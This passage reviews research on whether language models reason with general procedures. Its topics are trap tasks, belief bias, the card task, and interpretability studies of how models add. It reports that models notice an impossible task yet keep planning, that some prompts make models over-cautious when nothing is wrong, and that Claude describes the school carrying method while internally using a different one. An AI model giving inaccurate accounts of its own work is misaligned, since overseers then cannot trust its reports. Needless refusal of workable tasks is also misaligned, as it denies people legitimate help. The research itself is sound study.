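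Some of this compliance may also have been sensible. A helpful colleague might reply that a funnel won't hold sand but a bucket would, and that the job would then take 38 trips. Under the grading instructions, an answer that identifies the trap early but then calculates or plans at length counts as compliance, even if it first replaces the funnel.

### Asking for the same knowledge directly

To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues went back to the tasks on which four of them had noticed the problem and complied. They asked again in three ways. The first prompt warned that the task might be impossible and told the model to judge that before answering. The second revealed that the task was a trap and asked the model to explain it. The third dropped the task altogether and asked only about the underlying fact. The table gives the percentage of these failures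 that became correct answers:

| Prompt | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the task might be impossible | 98.8% | 92.9% | 60.1% | 89.6% |
| Statement that the task is a trap | 98.9% | 92.8% | 95.5% | 90.4% |
| Question about the fact alone | 96.5% | 90.1% | 94.1% | 91.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the way the tasks are framed suppresses knowledge that the models have. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, although the conclusion is plausible for funnels and sand. The experiment included only cases in which the model had already noticed the problem, so the model had shown the knowledge before it was asked again. It left out the 59.7% of DeepSeek R1's answers in which the model never raised the problem, and those are the cases in which the knowledge might be missing.

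The new prompts also reveal much of the answer. The second reveals that something in the task is impossible. In the third, the model judges whether a statement of the impossibility, such as "a slotted spoon can't hold water", is correct, so a model that agreed with everything would pass. Wu and colleagues don't report results from repeating the original prompt, which would probably have turned some failures into successes by chance.

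Even a perfect recovery rate would show only that the models know the facts. The relevant procedure is to check whether a plan could work before calculating its details, and to stop if it couldn't. A model that does this only when told to has the necessary abilities but hasn't learned to combine them unprompted.

Li and colleagues ran a better-controlled version of this test on their everyday questions. They added a clause that stated the hidden requirement without giving the answer, for instance that the couch is far too heavy to carry. For comparison, they instead added an irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's light grey cover. The relevant clause raised accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant one for Llama 4 Scout, by 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and by 11 for Qwen3-32B. With the relevant clause, all three models chose correctly about 97–99% of the time.

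These models could evidently act on a requirement once the question stated it, so they failed mainly because they did not identify it on their own. However, Li and colleagues added the clauses only to questions in which the requirement applied, so a clause that only made the models more cautious would also have raised their scores.

### Can a better prompt fix the problem?

Wu and colleagues report that a short instruction "substantially closes the gap". They tested three such instructions on all 1,145 tasks. The most effective was to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions were adequate, and to stop if they weren't. With it, GLM-5.1 avoided 57.4% of the traps instead of 25.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided 42.5% instead of 13.4%. The other two instructions raised GLM-5.1's score to 43.8% and 47.8%.

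These are big improvements, but the models still fail about half of the tasks, so "closes" is too strong. With the best instruction, GLM-5.1 failed to raise the problem in only 0.4% of its answers. In most of the remaining 42%, it presumably noticed the problem, early or late, and continued even though the prompt had told it to stop.

Li and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion. They planned 12 comparisons in advance, testing three instructions on each of four models. The instructions told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal down into steps and resources. They measured the change in selectivity, so an instruction did not score higher for making a model more cautious whether or not the hidden requirement applied.

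Testing 12 comparisons increases the risk of a false positive. If none of the instructions had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold would be

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Li and colleagues corrected for making 12 comparisons by multiplying the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on. The only improvement that remained significant was in DeepSeek R1's selectivity, which rose by 0.041 from 0.843 when the goal was broken down (p = 0.0032 × 12 = 0.038). Six of the 12 estimated changes were negative.

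An instruction can make a model less selective while barely changing its accuracy on questions with a real requirement. When GPT-5.4 had to list the necessary conditions, that accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points, but the model chose the cautious option 4.9 points more often when there was no requirement. Li and colleagues also tested a fourth instruction, which they left out of the 12 comparisons. It told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious option 31 points more often when there was no requirement, and its selectivity fell to about 0.53.

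SaliTrap can't detect this kind of harm because all its tasks are impossible, so a model that objected to every request would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues would need minimal pairs here too, such as the same task with a bucket instead of the funnel. Without these pairs, the improvements could come from better checking, a greater tendency to object, or both.

The two sets of results can both be right. In Li and colleagues' test, the four models already chose correctly 87–100% of the time when a requirement applied, so there was little room for improvement in those cases. Also, only Wu and colleagues instructed the models to stop if the task was impossible. Li and colleagues tried a single wording of each instruction, and some of their margins of error are wide enough to include a modest benefit. For Claude Opus 4.6, the effect of listing the conditions could range from a loss of 0.04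 to a gain of 0.10.

Still, if the models only needed a reminder, Li and colleagues' instructions should have helped most where a model often missed the requirement. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest accuracy of the four models on questions with a requirement, yet telling it to list the conditions lowered that accuracy by 3.1 points, and telling it to break down the goal lowered it by 5.4. In their earlier set of 500 prompts, listing the conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the gain came from questions without a requirement. On questions with one, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

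### People are affected by content too

People also reason worse about some content than about other content, even when the logic is identical. Psychologists call this a content effect. One kind is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example:

- All canines are cats.
- All canines are dogs.
- Therefore, some dogs are cats.

The conclusion is absurd, but the argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. Take any canine. It is a cat by the first premise and a dog by the second, so at least one dog is a cat. (This assumes, as traditional logic does, that canines exist.)

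People also accept invalid arguments because they find the conclusion believable. If all students read, and some readers write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, since the essay writers might all be non-students. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised another test in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people are asked which ones they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 can break the rule. Most people choose D but tend to pick 3 instead of 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. They see that they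 have to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new versions of these problems to five models and nearly 1,000 people. On the arguments, people and all five models were significantly more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. Arguments that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models, even among arguments of the same type. On a much simpler task, completing statements such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", neither people nor models made significantly more mistakes when the right answer was absurd.

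The card task was much harder. Everyone had to choose two of the four cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than that, and a bonus for the right answer made no clear difference. The slowest 15% of people beat chance, but only on realistic rules. Realistic rules clearly helped three of the five models, and the evidence for the other two was borderline.

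### Belief bias in newer models

Newer models do far better on the card task but still depend on its content. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 80 rules about what someone must or must not do, such as that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled, with 80 arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. These are some of the scores without worked examples:

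| Model | Rules about duties | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |

Fewer than 10% of people usually solve the arbitrary version, so even Gemma's 38.8% is good by comparison. The top three models, all reasoning models, still lost 30 to 45 points when the rule was arbitrary. Familiarity may not be the only reason for the drop, because the two kinds of rule pose slightly different problems. A nurse without gloves breaks the rule but doesn't make it false, whereas a single wrong card shows that a rule about cards is false.

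Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured belief bias in ten newer models with arguments like the one about canines. Two of the models had these accuracies when they answered directly:

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 100% | 97.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 60.9% | 60.9% |
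| Invalid, believable conclusion | 67.5% | 90.8% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 98.0% | 97.1% |

To put a number on the bias, they averaged the accuracy lost on valid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable and the accuracy lost on invalid arguments when it was believable. For Qwen2.5-32B that is

½ × [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] = 34.8 points

The bias is 21.3 points for Qwen3-14B. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the bias fell to 9.6 and 1.4 points. They could therefore judge most of these arguments correctly, and their direct answers understated that ability. Unlike SaliTrap, this test includes both valid and invalid arguments, so a model can't do well by rejecting everything.

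### What causes belief bias inside a model?

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias in the models' internal states. They recorded the state just before each answer, averaged it over the arguments the model went on to call valid, and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. This gave a direction in the model's internal space that separates "valid" from "invalid". They found a direction separating "true" from "false" in the same way, by asking about single statements.

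The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models, compared with at most 0.13 for unrelated concepts. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the true/false direction could reverse a model's judgment of whether an argument was valid. So the models appear to represent validity and truth in partly the same way, which would explain why an absurd conclusion makes a valid argument look invalid to them.

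This can't be the whole explanation, because writing out the reasoning greatly reduced the bias without significantly changing how similar the two directions were. Part of that similarity may also come from a general tendency to approve, since "valid" and "true" are both favourable verdicts.

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) suggests that the ability is present but other knowledge interferes with it. The paper studies how GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model first favors repeating B from the opening sentence. An attention head then suppresses B, which has appeared twice, and other heads pass information about C to the end of the text. This circuit works for any letters. It is still necessary when real words replace the letters, but heads that carry knowledge about the world then also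 influence the answer.

A model can complete this argument by avoiding the repeated term, without working out what the premises imply, so this isn't necessarily a logical procedure with some interference from beliefs. Kim and colleagues conclude that the mechanism doesn't depend on content but isn't made of general logical rules.

### Do similar mistakes have the same cause?

Content effects are weak evidence that models have no general procedures, because people show them too. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the arbitrary card problems. We don't conclude from this that mathematicians can't reason logically. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against requiring near-perfect performance from models in research on grammar while excusing people's mistakes as slips. This warning should also apply to tests of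 logical reasoning.

But the excuse works for mathematicians because there is so much other evidence of their ability, such as the proofs they write and the fact that they can see the mistake when someone points it out. Making the same mistakes as people isn't evidence that a model has the ability. GPT-OSS-120B's perfect score on rules about duties is better evidence, because half of those rules had a "not" in the first part and half had one in the second, so picking the cards that the rule mentions would often have been wrong. Its 70% score on arbitrary rules suggests that whatever it does is either not fully general or not fully reliable.

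Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways models could have acquired belief bias. Models may have copied it from text in which people reason badly about unfamiliar or absurd things, in which case they could reproduce the mistakes without sharing the mental process behind them. Or the bias may develop independently because it is useful, since most of what people encounter and models read is believable. Bertolazzi and colleagues lean toward a version of the second explanation. They suspect models rarely see valid arguments with false premises in training, and so never learn to separate validity from truth. Neither team changed the training data to test these ideas.

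*Wrong for the Right Reason?* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2025) reports that models sometimes answer questions about everyday situations correctly for the wrong reason. Some mistakes that look catastrophic come from applying the wrong picture of the situation, often much as people do. The details of the mistakes are therefore more informative than the overall score, and on logic problems they only partly match people's. In Lampinen and colleagues' card task, models were less likely than people to pick the two cards named in the rule and more likely to pick a card like the F, which the rule doesn't cover, though this pattern depended somewhat on how the researchers scored the answers. When people judge arguments, their main error is accepting an invalid one because they believe its conclusion. Qwen3-14B did that only 9% of the time when it answered directly, but it rejected 39% of valid arguments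 with unbelievable conclusions.

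## What do models compute inside when they add two numbers?

Wrong answers are only indirect evidence of a model's method. Its internal steps are easier to study when it adds two numbers, because we know an addition procedure that always works and what each step of that procedure should produce. We have no full description of how Qwen3-14B judges an argument, for example, so we have little to compare its internal steps with on that task.

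That procedure is the school method, column addition with carrying. If a_i and b_i are the digits in column i, counting from the right, and c_i is the carry into that column, then

digit_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) mod 10

c_(i+1) = 1 if a_i + b_i + c_i ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise

Here "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10. The same step works in every column, so the numbers can have any length. If a model adds this way, its internal state should contain the column sums and the carries, and changing a carry should change the next digit.

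A model could also use a procedure other than the school method that is just as reliable. The school method doesn't suit language models well, because it works from right to left, while models write from left to right. Llama 3, the family of open models that most of this research uses, doesn't write small numbers digit by digit. It treats every number up to 999 as a single token, so it has to produce any sum in that range all at once.

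### Finding the parts that matter

The main tool is activation patching. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) applied it to problems such as 226 − 68 = 158:

1. They ran the model on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17 = 38, and recorded the output of every component.
2. They ran it on 226 − 68 and replaced the output of one component with the recorded output.
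3. They compared the probabilities of 158 and 38 before and after the replacement.

If P is a probability before the replacement and P* the same probability afterwards, the component's effect is

E = ½ [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

Suppose a replacement raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers the probability of 158 from 80% to 40%. The first fraction is 2 and the second is 1, so E is 1.5. A component that isn't involved in the calculation has an effect of about zero.

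Only a few attention heads had a large effect. Each copied one of the numbers or the operator to the position of the equals sign. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that process one position in the text at a time, did the rest of the computation. From the middle of the model onward, the MLPs at the equals sign produced the answer.

The copying can take only two layers. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B sums of three numbers. In roughly the first half of the model's 32 layers, they blocked information about the particular numbers from moving between positions. They then let two layers copy the numbers to the last position, and after that only the last position could go on calculating. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model had solved, so it evidently doesn't need to add the first two numbers before the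 third arrives. The same restrictions worked less well on sums of two numbers (85.4%), which they were not designed for.

### Adding on a circle

The most complete account of how a network adds comes from a much smaller model doing a slightly different kind of addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic the numbers start again from 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 100 + 20 is 7.

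The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It received each number as an unrelated symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. It still learned to correctly add nearly all the pairs it had never seen.

Its method turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The calculation has four steps:

1. Look up the positions of a and b on a circle, which are the cosines and sines of wa and wb.
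2. Combine them into the position of a + b:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Give every possible answer c the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
4. Do the same for several frequencies, add up the scores and choose the c with the highest total.

The right answer always gets the highest score. A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. The angle in step 3 is 2πk(a + b − c)/113, so the score is 1 only if 113 divides k(a + b − c). Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, 113 must divide a + b − c, which makes c the right answer. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113 from large sums, because going past a full turn has the same effect.

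Addition modulo 7 is small enough to work through by hand. Take 5 + 4, which is 2 modulo 7. With k = 1, the two numbers are 5/7 and 4/7 of a turn. Together they make 9/7 of a turn, which is the same position as 2/7. These are the scores for each possible answer:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
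| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to find the answer, but 2 scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Adding the second frequency increases the gap to 1.60. Using more than one frequency matters much more with 113 possible answers. With k = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

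Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions clearly worse, whereas removing everything except those five slightly improved them. Most of the neurons (433 of 512) closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with their formulas did not change accuracy.

This fully counts as a procedure for the task the network learned, because it gives the right answer for every pair. Other procedures are possible. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led similar networks to qualitatively different methods.

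### From memorized answers to a method

The network began by memorizing. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

To find out what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's output at different points in training and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. If the network is recalling stored answers, removing them should make little difference. They found three phases:

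- **Up to about pass 1,400**, the network memorized the training pairs and didn't use the five frequencies.
- **From 1,400 to 9,400**, removing the frequencies did more and more damage, although the network still failed on new pairs.
- **From 9,400 to 14,000**, the memorized answers faded and accuracy on new pairs shot up.

So the general method developed gradually, and most of it was in place before tests on new pairs would have revealed it. Someone who tested the network at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorized the training pairs, which was no longer true.

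The network probably switched because its training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Storing thousands of separate answers requires larger weights than the circular method, so the penalty favoured the circular method once both gave the right answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never switched. With enough training data, there was no delay.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a "lottery ticket" mechanism to explain why training reliably produces such frequencies from random starting weights. In this kind of mechanism, chance differences in the starting weights determine which parts of a network end up performing the computation.

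In Du and colleagues' experiment with random wrong sums, the network learned to add before it memorized the exceptions, so memorizing doesn't always come first. We can't assume either order holds for a large language model, which learns arithmetic from scattered examples in text while it learns everything else.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied larger models and found no method as tidy as the circular one. They focused on Llama 3 8B but also studied three other models with 6 to 70 billion weights, examining the neurons in the layers that produce the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

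Many of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others activate when the first number is even, or when the two numbers are the same. Several rules apply to 226 − 68, and each makes 158 a little more likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

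A few weak rules can together identify a single number. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts even results, and a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 get all three boosts. A fourth neuron that boosts results with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 would single out 158.

An automatic comparison matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. (It counted a match when the problems that most excited a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule covers.) Nikankin and colleagues then switched neurons off in two ways:

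- **By rule.** They switched off every neuron that followed a given rule. Accuracy on the problems covered by the rule fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems.
- **By problem.** For each problem, they worked out which rules should apply and switched off some of the matching neurons. This did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons that follow other rules.

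The second result is stronger because it shows that the rules predict which neurons the model needs for a particular problem. The first also fits the idea that several rules support each answer, since the model often still answered correctly after losing one.

On the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong, more neurons had matching rules on average than on the problems it solved, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. A shortage of rules therefore did not cause the errors. Nikankin and colleagues also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through its training. Its neurons acquired their rules gradually, and the researchers saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, or of anything like grokking.

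"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that models add using many simple rules, rather than a robust algorithm or memorization. The evidence for these rules is good, but they describe what neurons respond to and leave open how the model calculates it. For example, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 has to be active for both 226 − 68 and 190 − 30, so it can't depend on either number alone. That neuron, or something before it, must already have subtracted one number from the other, at least roughly.

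### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose that models add numbers in a way that resembles the circular method. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 98.0%.

They describe a model's internal state for a number a with nine quantities. One is a itself. The other eight are its positions on four circles, with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

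cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. A number's position on the circle of period 2 shows whether it is odd or even, and its position on the circle of period 10 gives its last digit. For 36 + 59, the last digits 6 and 9 are at 6/10 and 9/10 of a turn on the circle of period 10. These add up to one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same positions on all four circles, so only their positions on the line distinguish them.

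Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this description by patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted a state built from the nine quantities for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual state and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of quantities. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the fit isn't just due to the formula's flexibility.

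In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm and conclude that models trained on general text learn real mathematical algorithms.

There is strong evidence that models represent numbers this way, but weaker evidence that they add by rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as Nanda and colleagues' network, but they could not isolate that step. If the model represents 95 like any other number, we would expect a helix for 95 at the last position however the model reached it. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. On some other tasks, such as multiplying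 by 1.5, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary, so it probably leaves out part of how these models represent numbers.

An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), describes a different division of work. It reports that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, using slowly repeating patterns, while attention layers mainly work out remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even, using quickly repeating patterns.

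### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A similar division between size and remainder turned up in a commercial model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute built from "features", units that each respond to something a person can usually recognize, and mapped which features influenced which. They found two paths:

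- **Rough size.** Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model needs both paths to get the answer. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5, the correct sum is the number with that last digit closest to the estimate. Here the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, so the answer is 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. This method also avoids carrying, because the estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

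When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, but the map for that conversation showed the same two paths as before. Training text contains many explanations of carrying, so the model could learn to give that explanation separately from learning to add. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of which procedure it used, even when the one it describes would have worked.

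The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that contained no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a measurement beginning at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model was adding the last digits.

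This is good evidence that the model reuses the same arithmetic for many purposes. But it comes from a few hand-picked examples, and the substitute only approximates the model. The map also treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it doesn't explain how the journal reference led Claude to add.

### Separate circuits for separate digits

The school method also handles each digit separately, including the last. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. They used sums without carrying, such as 347 + 231 = 578. They copied the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into the calculation of 347 + 231. If those neurons handle only the last digit, the answer should change to 573.

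In Llama 3 8B, this worked in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. When the answer changed only in part, the probability still moved mainly toward the expected number. The rates were lower in Llama 3 70B, between 15% and 33.5%. These models read 347 as a single token, so the input doesn't force them to split numbers into digits.

However, the three groups used in the swap included, on average, about 60% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Many of these neurons probably respond to a digit without being essential to the sum.

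The main test of a digit-by-digit method is whether it can carry. Baeumel and colleagues copied the units group's activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231, which equals 578. If the carry had transferred too, the answer would have been 582, but the model moved mainly toward 572. The units group evidently doesn't pass a carry to the tens. Baeumel and colleagues infer that the model handles carries elsewhere, but no one has found where, so the account still lacks the step that connects the columns.

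Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, found information about carries in a version of Llama 3 8B. He trained probes to read several facts from each layer. Carries became readable from about layer 14 and were almost perfectly readable by layer 19. The sum also became almost perfectly readable at about that depth, but its individual digits became fully readable only near layer 28. The right answer usually became the model's top choice even later, most often at layer 30.

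Yan takes this sequence as a sign that the model computes sums and doesn't just recall them. The sequence doesn't look much like the school method, in which you work out the digits first and build the sum from them. But the order may partly reflect how he built the tests. One set of probes had to identify sums within a narrow range, such as 500 to 509, where the last digit is enough to identify the sum. Since Yan didn't alter the carry information, his results can't show that the model uses it.

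### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If these neurons perform a general operation, they should also be active when a sum appears in a word problem or a line of Python. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) tested this on three Llama 3 models. The format affects accuracy. Llama 3 8B solved 75.4% of multiplications written in symbols, 96.9% of those written as code and 65.3% of those written as word problems.

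The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved most of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, while removing them hurt performance much more than removing random neurons did.

Naganna and colleagues then took additions that the model solved in one format but failed in another. Copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful attempt into the failed one repaired more than 97% of the failures, while copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in each format and that failures come from the circuit's state.

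The repair is weaker evidence for this than the 97% figure makes it seem. The copied activity came from a run in which the model had already computed the right answer, and from layers where that answer was becoming readable, so copying it may simply have supplied the answer. But the later layers must at least represent answers in much the same way in all three formats, or copying the activity would not have worked.

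It is also less clear whether the shared neurons have the same function in each format. Only 53.9% of those used for addition matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and the average across the four operations was 30.6%. The match was usually partial, with the sets of rule types overlapping well above chance. So a neuron that takes part in a sum written in symbols often takes part in the same sum written in words, but may respond to somewhat different features of it.

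### Do these findings conflict?

The disagreements between these papers are smaller than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how a model represents numbers, Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons respond to, and Baeumel and colleagues describe what large groups of neurons do. All three descriptions could be true of the same calculation. A neuron that reads the circle of period 2 will respond to even numbers, and one that reads the circle of period 10 will respond to a last digit. These neurons would seem to follow unrelated rules if you looked at them one at a time.

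Baeumel and colleagues similarly suggest that heuristics may be pieces of digit circuits. Among the neurons they inspected, one that responds to even results belonged to the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They examined only a small sample by eye, so this is still a hypothesis.

A model that adds up weak evidence can still be using an algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' network adds up scores from five frequencies. Each frequency gives some wrong answers a high score, and only the total identifies the right one. We call this method an algorithm because we can prove that the right answer always has the highest total. Nobody has a comparable proof for Llama 3 or Claude.

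Some of the differences are probably real. Nikankin and colleagues regard the repeating patterns as one part of a larger mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark consider them central to it. Different models may also add in different ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2, which reads numbers one digit at a time, must need extra steps to combine the digits. Most of this work covers models with 1 to 70 billion weights released in 2024 or earlier, so it may not describe how the strongest current models add.

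### When do partial rules make a procedure?

To count as a procedure, a collection of rules must first cover every case, which means that the rules that apply to each pair of numbers must together favour the right answer. Llama 3 8B comes close. It solved all 1,000 of Baeumel and colleagues' three-digit additions, which involved no carrying and came with a worked example, but only 96.2% of Mamidanna and colleagues' sums of two numbers up to 100. Coverage isn't enough, however, because a table with a million entries could cover all the sums of two numbers below 1,000, and using it would be recall.

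The rules must also compose, meaning that one step can use the result of another, whatever that result is. In the school method, the tens column uses the carry in the same way whichever digits produced it. In a small example of composition, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed (4 + 5) × 3. The features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer 9 but also supplied 9 to the multiplication, and the model answered 27. There is less evidence of composition within a single sum, because researchers have not yet shown how a carry gets from one column to the next.

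Longer numbers are the hardest test and the one with the least evidence. The school method handles them by repeating the same step more times. A rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with six-digit sums. Claude's two paths would not extend easily either, because an estimate of a sum near 700,000 would still have to be within 5 of the true value. The model would need more rules for the digits in between, and some way of carrying.

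Most studies of models' internals don't run this test because they use numbers that fit in a single token. Yan measured accuracy on sums of one to six digits, where his Llama model scored 97.3% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.6%. But these are averages over all lengths, so they don't show how quickly accuracy falls as numbers grow. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 became less accurate as sums grew longer, which looks more like a method that works over a limited range of lengths than one that repeats the same reliable step. A model can repeat a step only a limited number of times unless it writes out its work, as people do in long multiplication.

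A bag of heuristics could also explain why GPT-4 did so badly in base 9. In base 10, numbers ending in 5 and 7 always have a sum ending in 2. In base 9 the sum ends in 3, so a model that applied the base-10 rule there would always get the last digit wrong. Nobody has looked inside GPT-4 to check whether it uses such rules.

### Is there more to reasoning than heuristics?

Some people on internet forums argue more broadly that reasoning may be nothing more than a big enough bag of heuristics. In one such discussion, a sceptic cited a proof that even very simple next-token predictors can carry out any algorithm if they write out the steps, and concluded that following an algorithm is weaker evidence of intelligence than it seems.

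Another participant replied that the proof shows only that many different mechanisms can compute the same things. Mathematicians have shown that folded paper can, in principle, carry out any computation that a computer can. If engineers built a strong Go program out of origami, the paper would be no reason to deny that the program reasons about Go. Likewise, finding simple rules inside a model doesn't show that the model isn't reasoning, since any mechanism looks simple when broken into small enough pieces.

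The sceptic accepted this but had a different worry, that models might be "sphexish", following routines that look purposeful until something interrupts them. The word comes from *Sphex*, a digger wasp that drags its prey to its burrow and leaves it outside while it inspects the burrow. According to a well-known story, if someone moves the prey a few centimetres during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, over and over. The other participant thought models probably contain both such routines and fairly clean algorithms, and that reasoning models were moving toward the algorithms.

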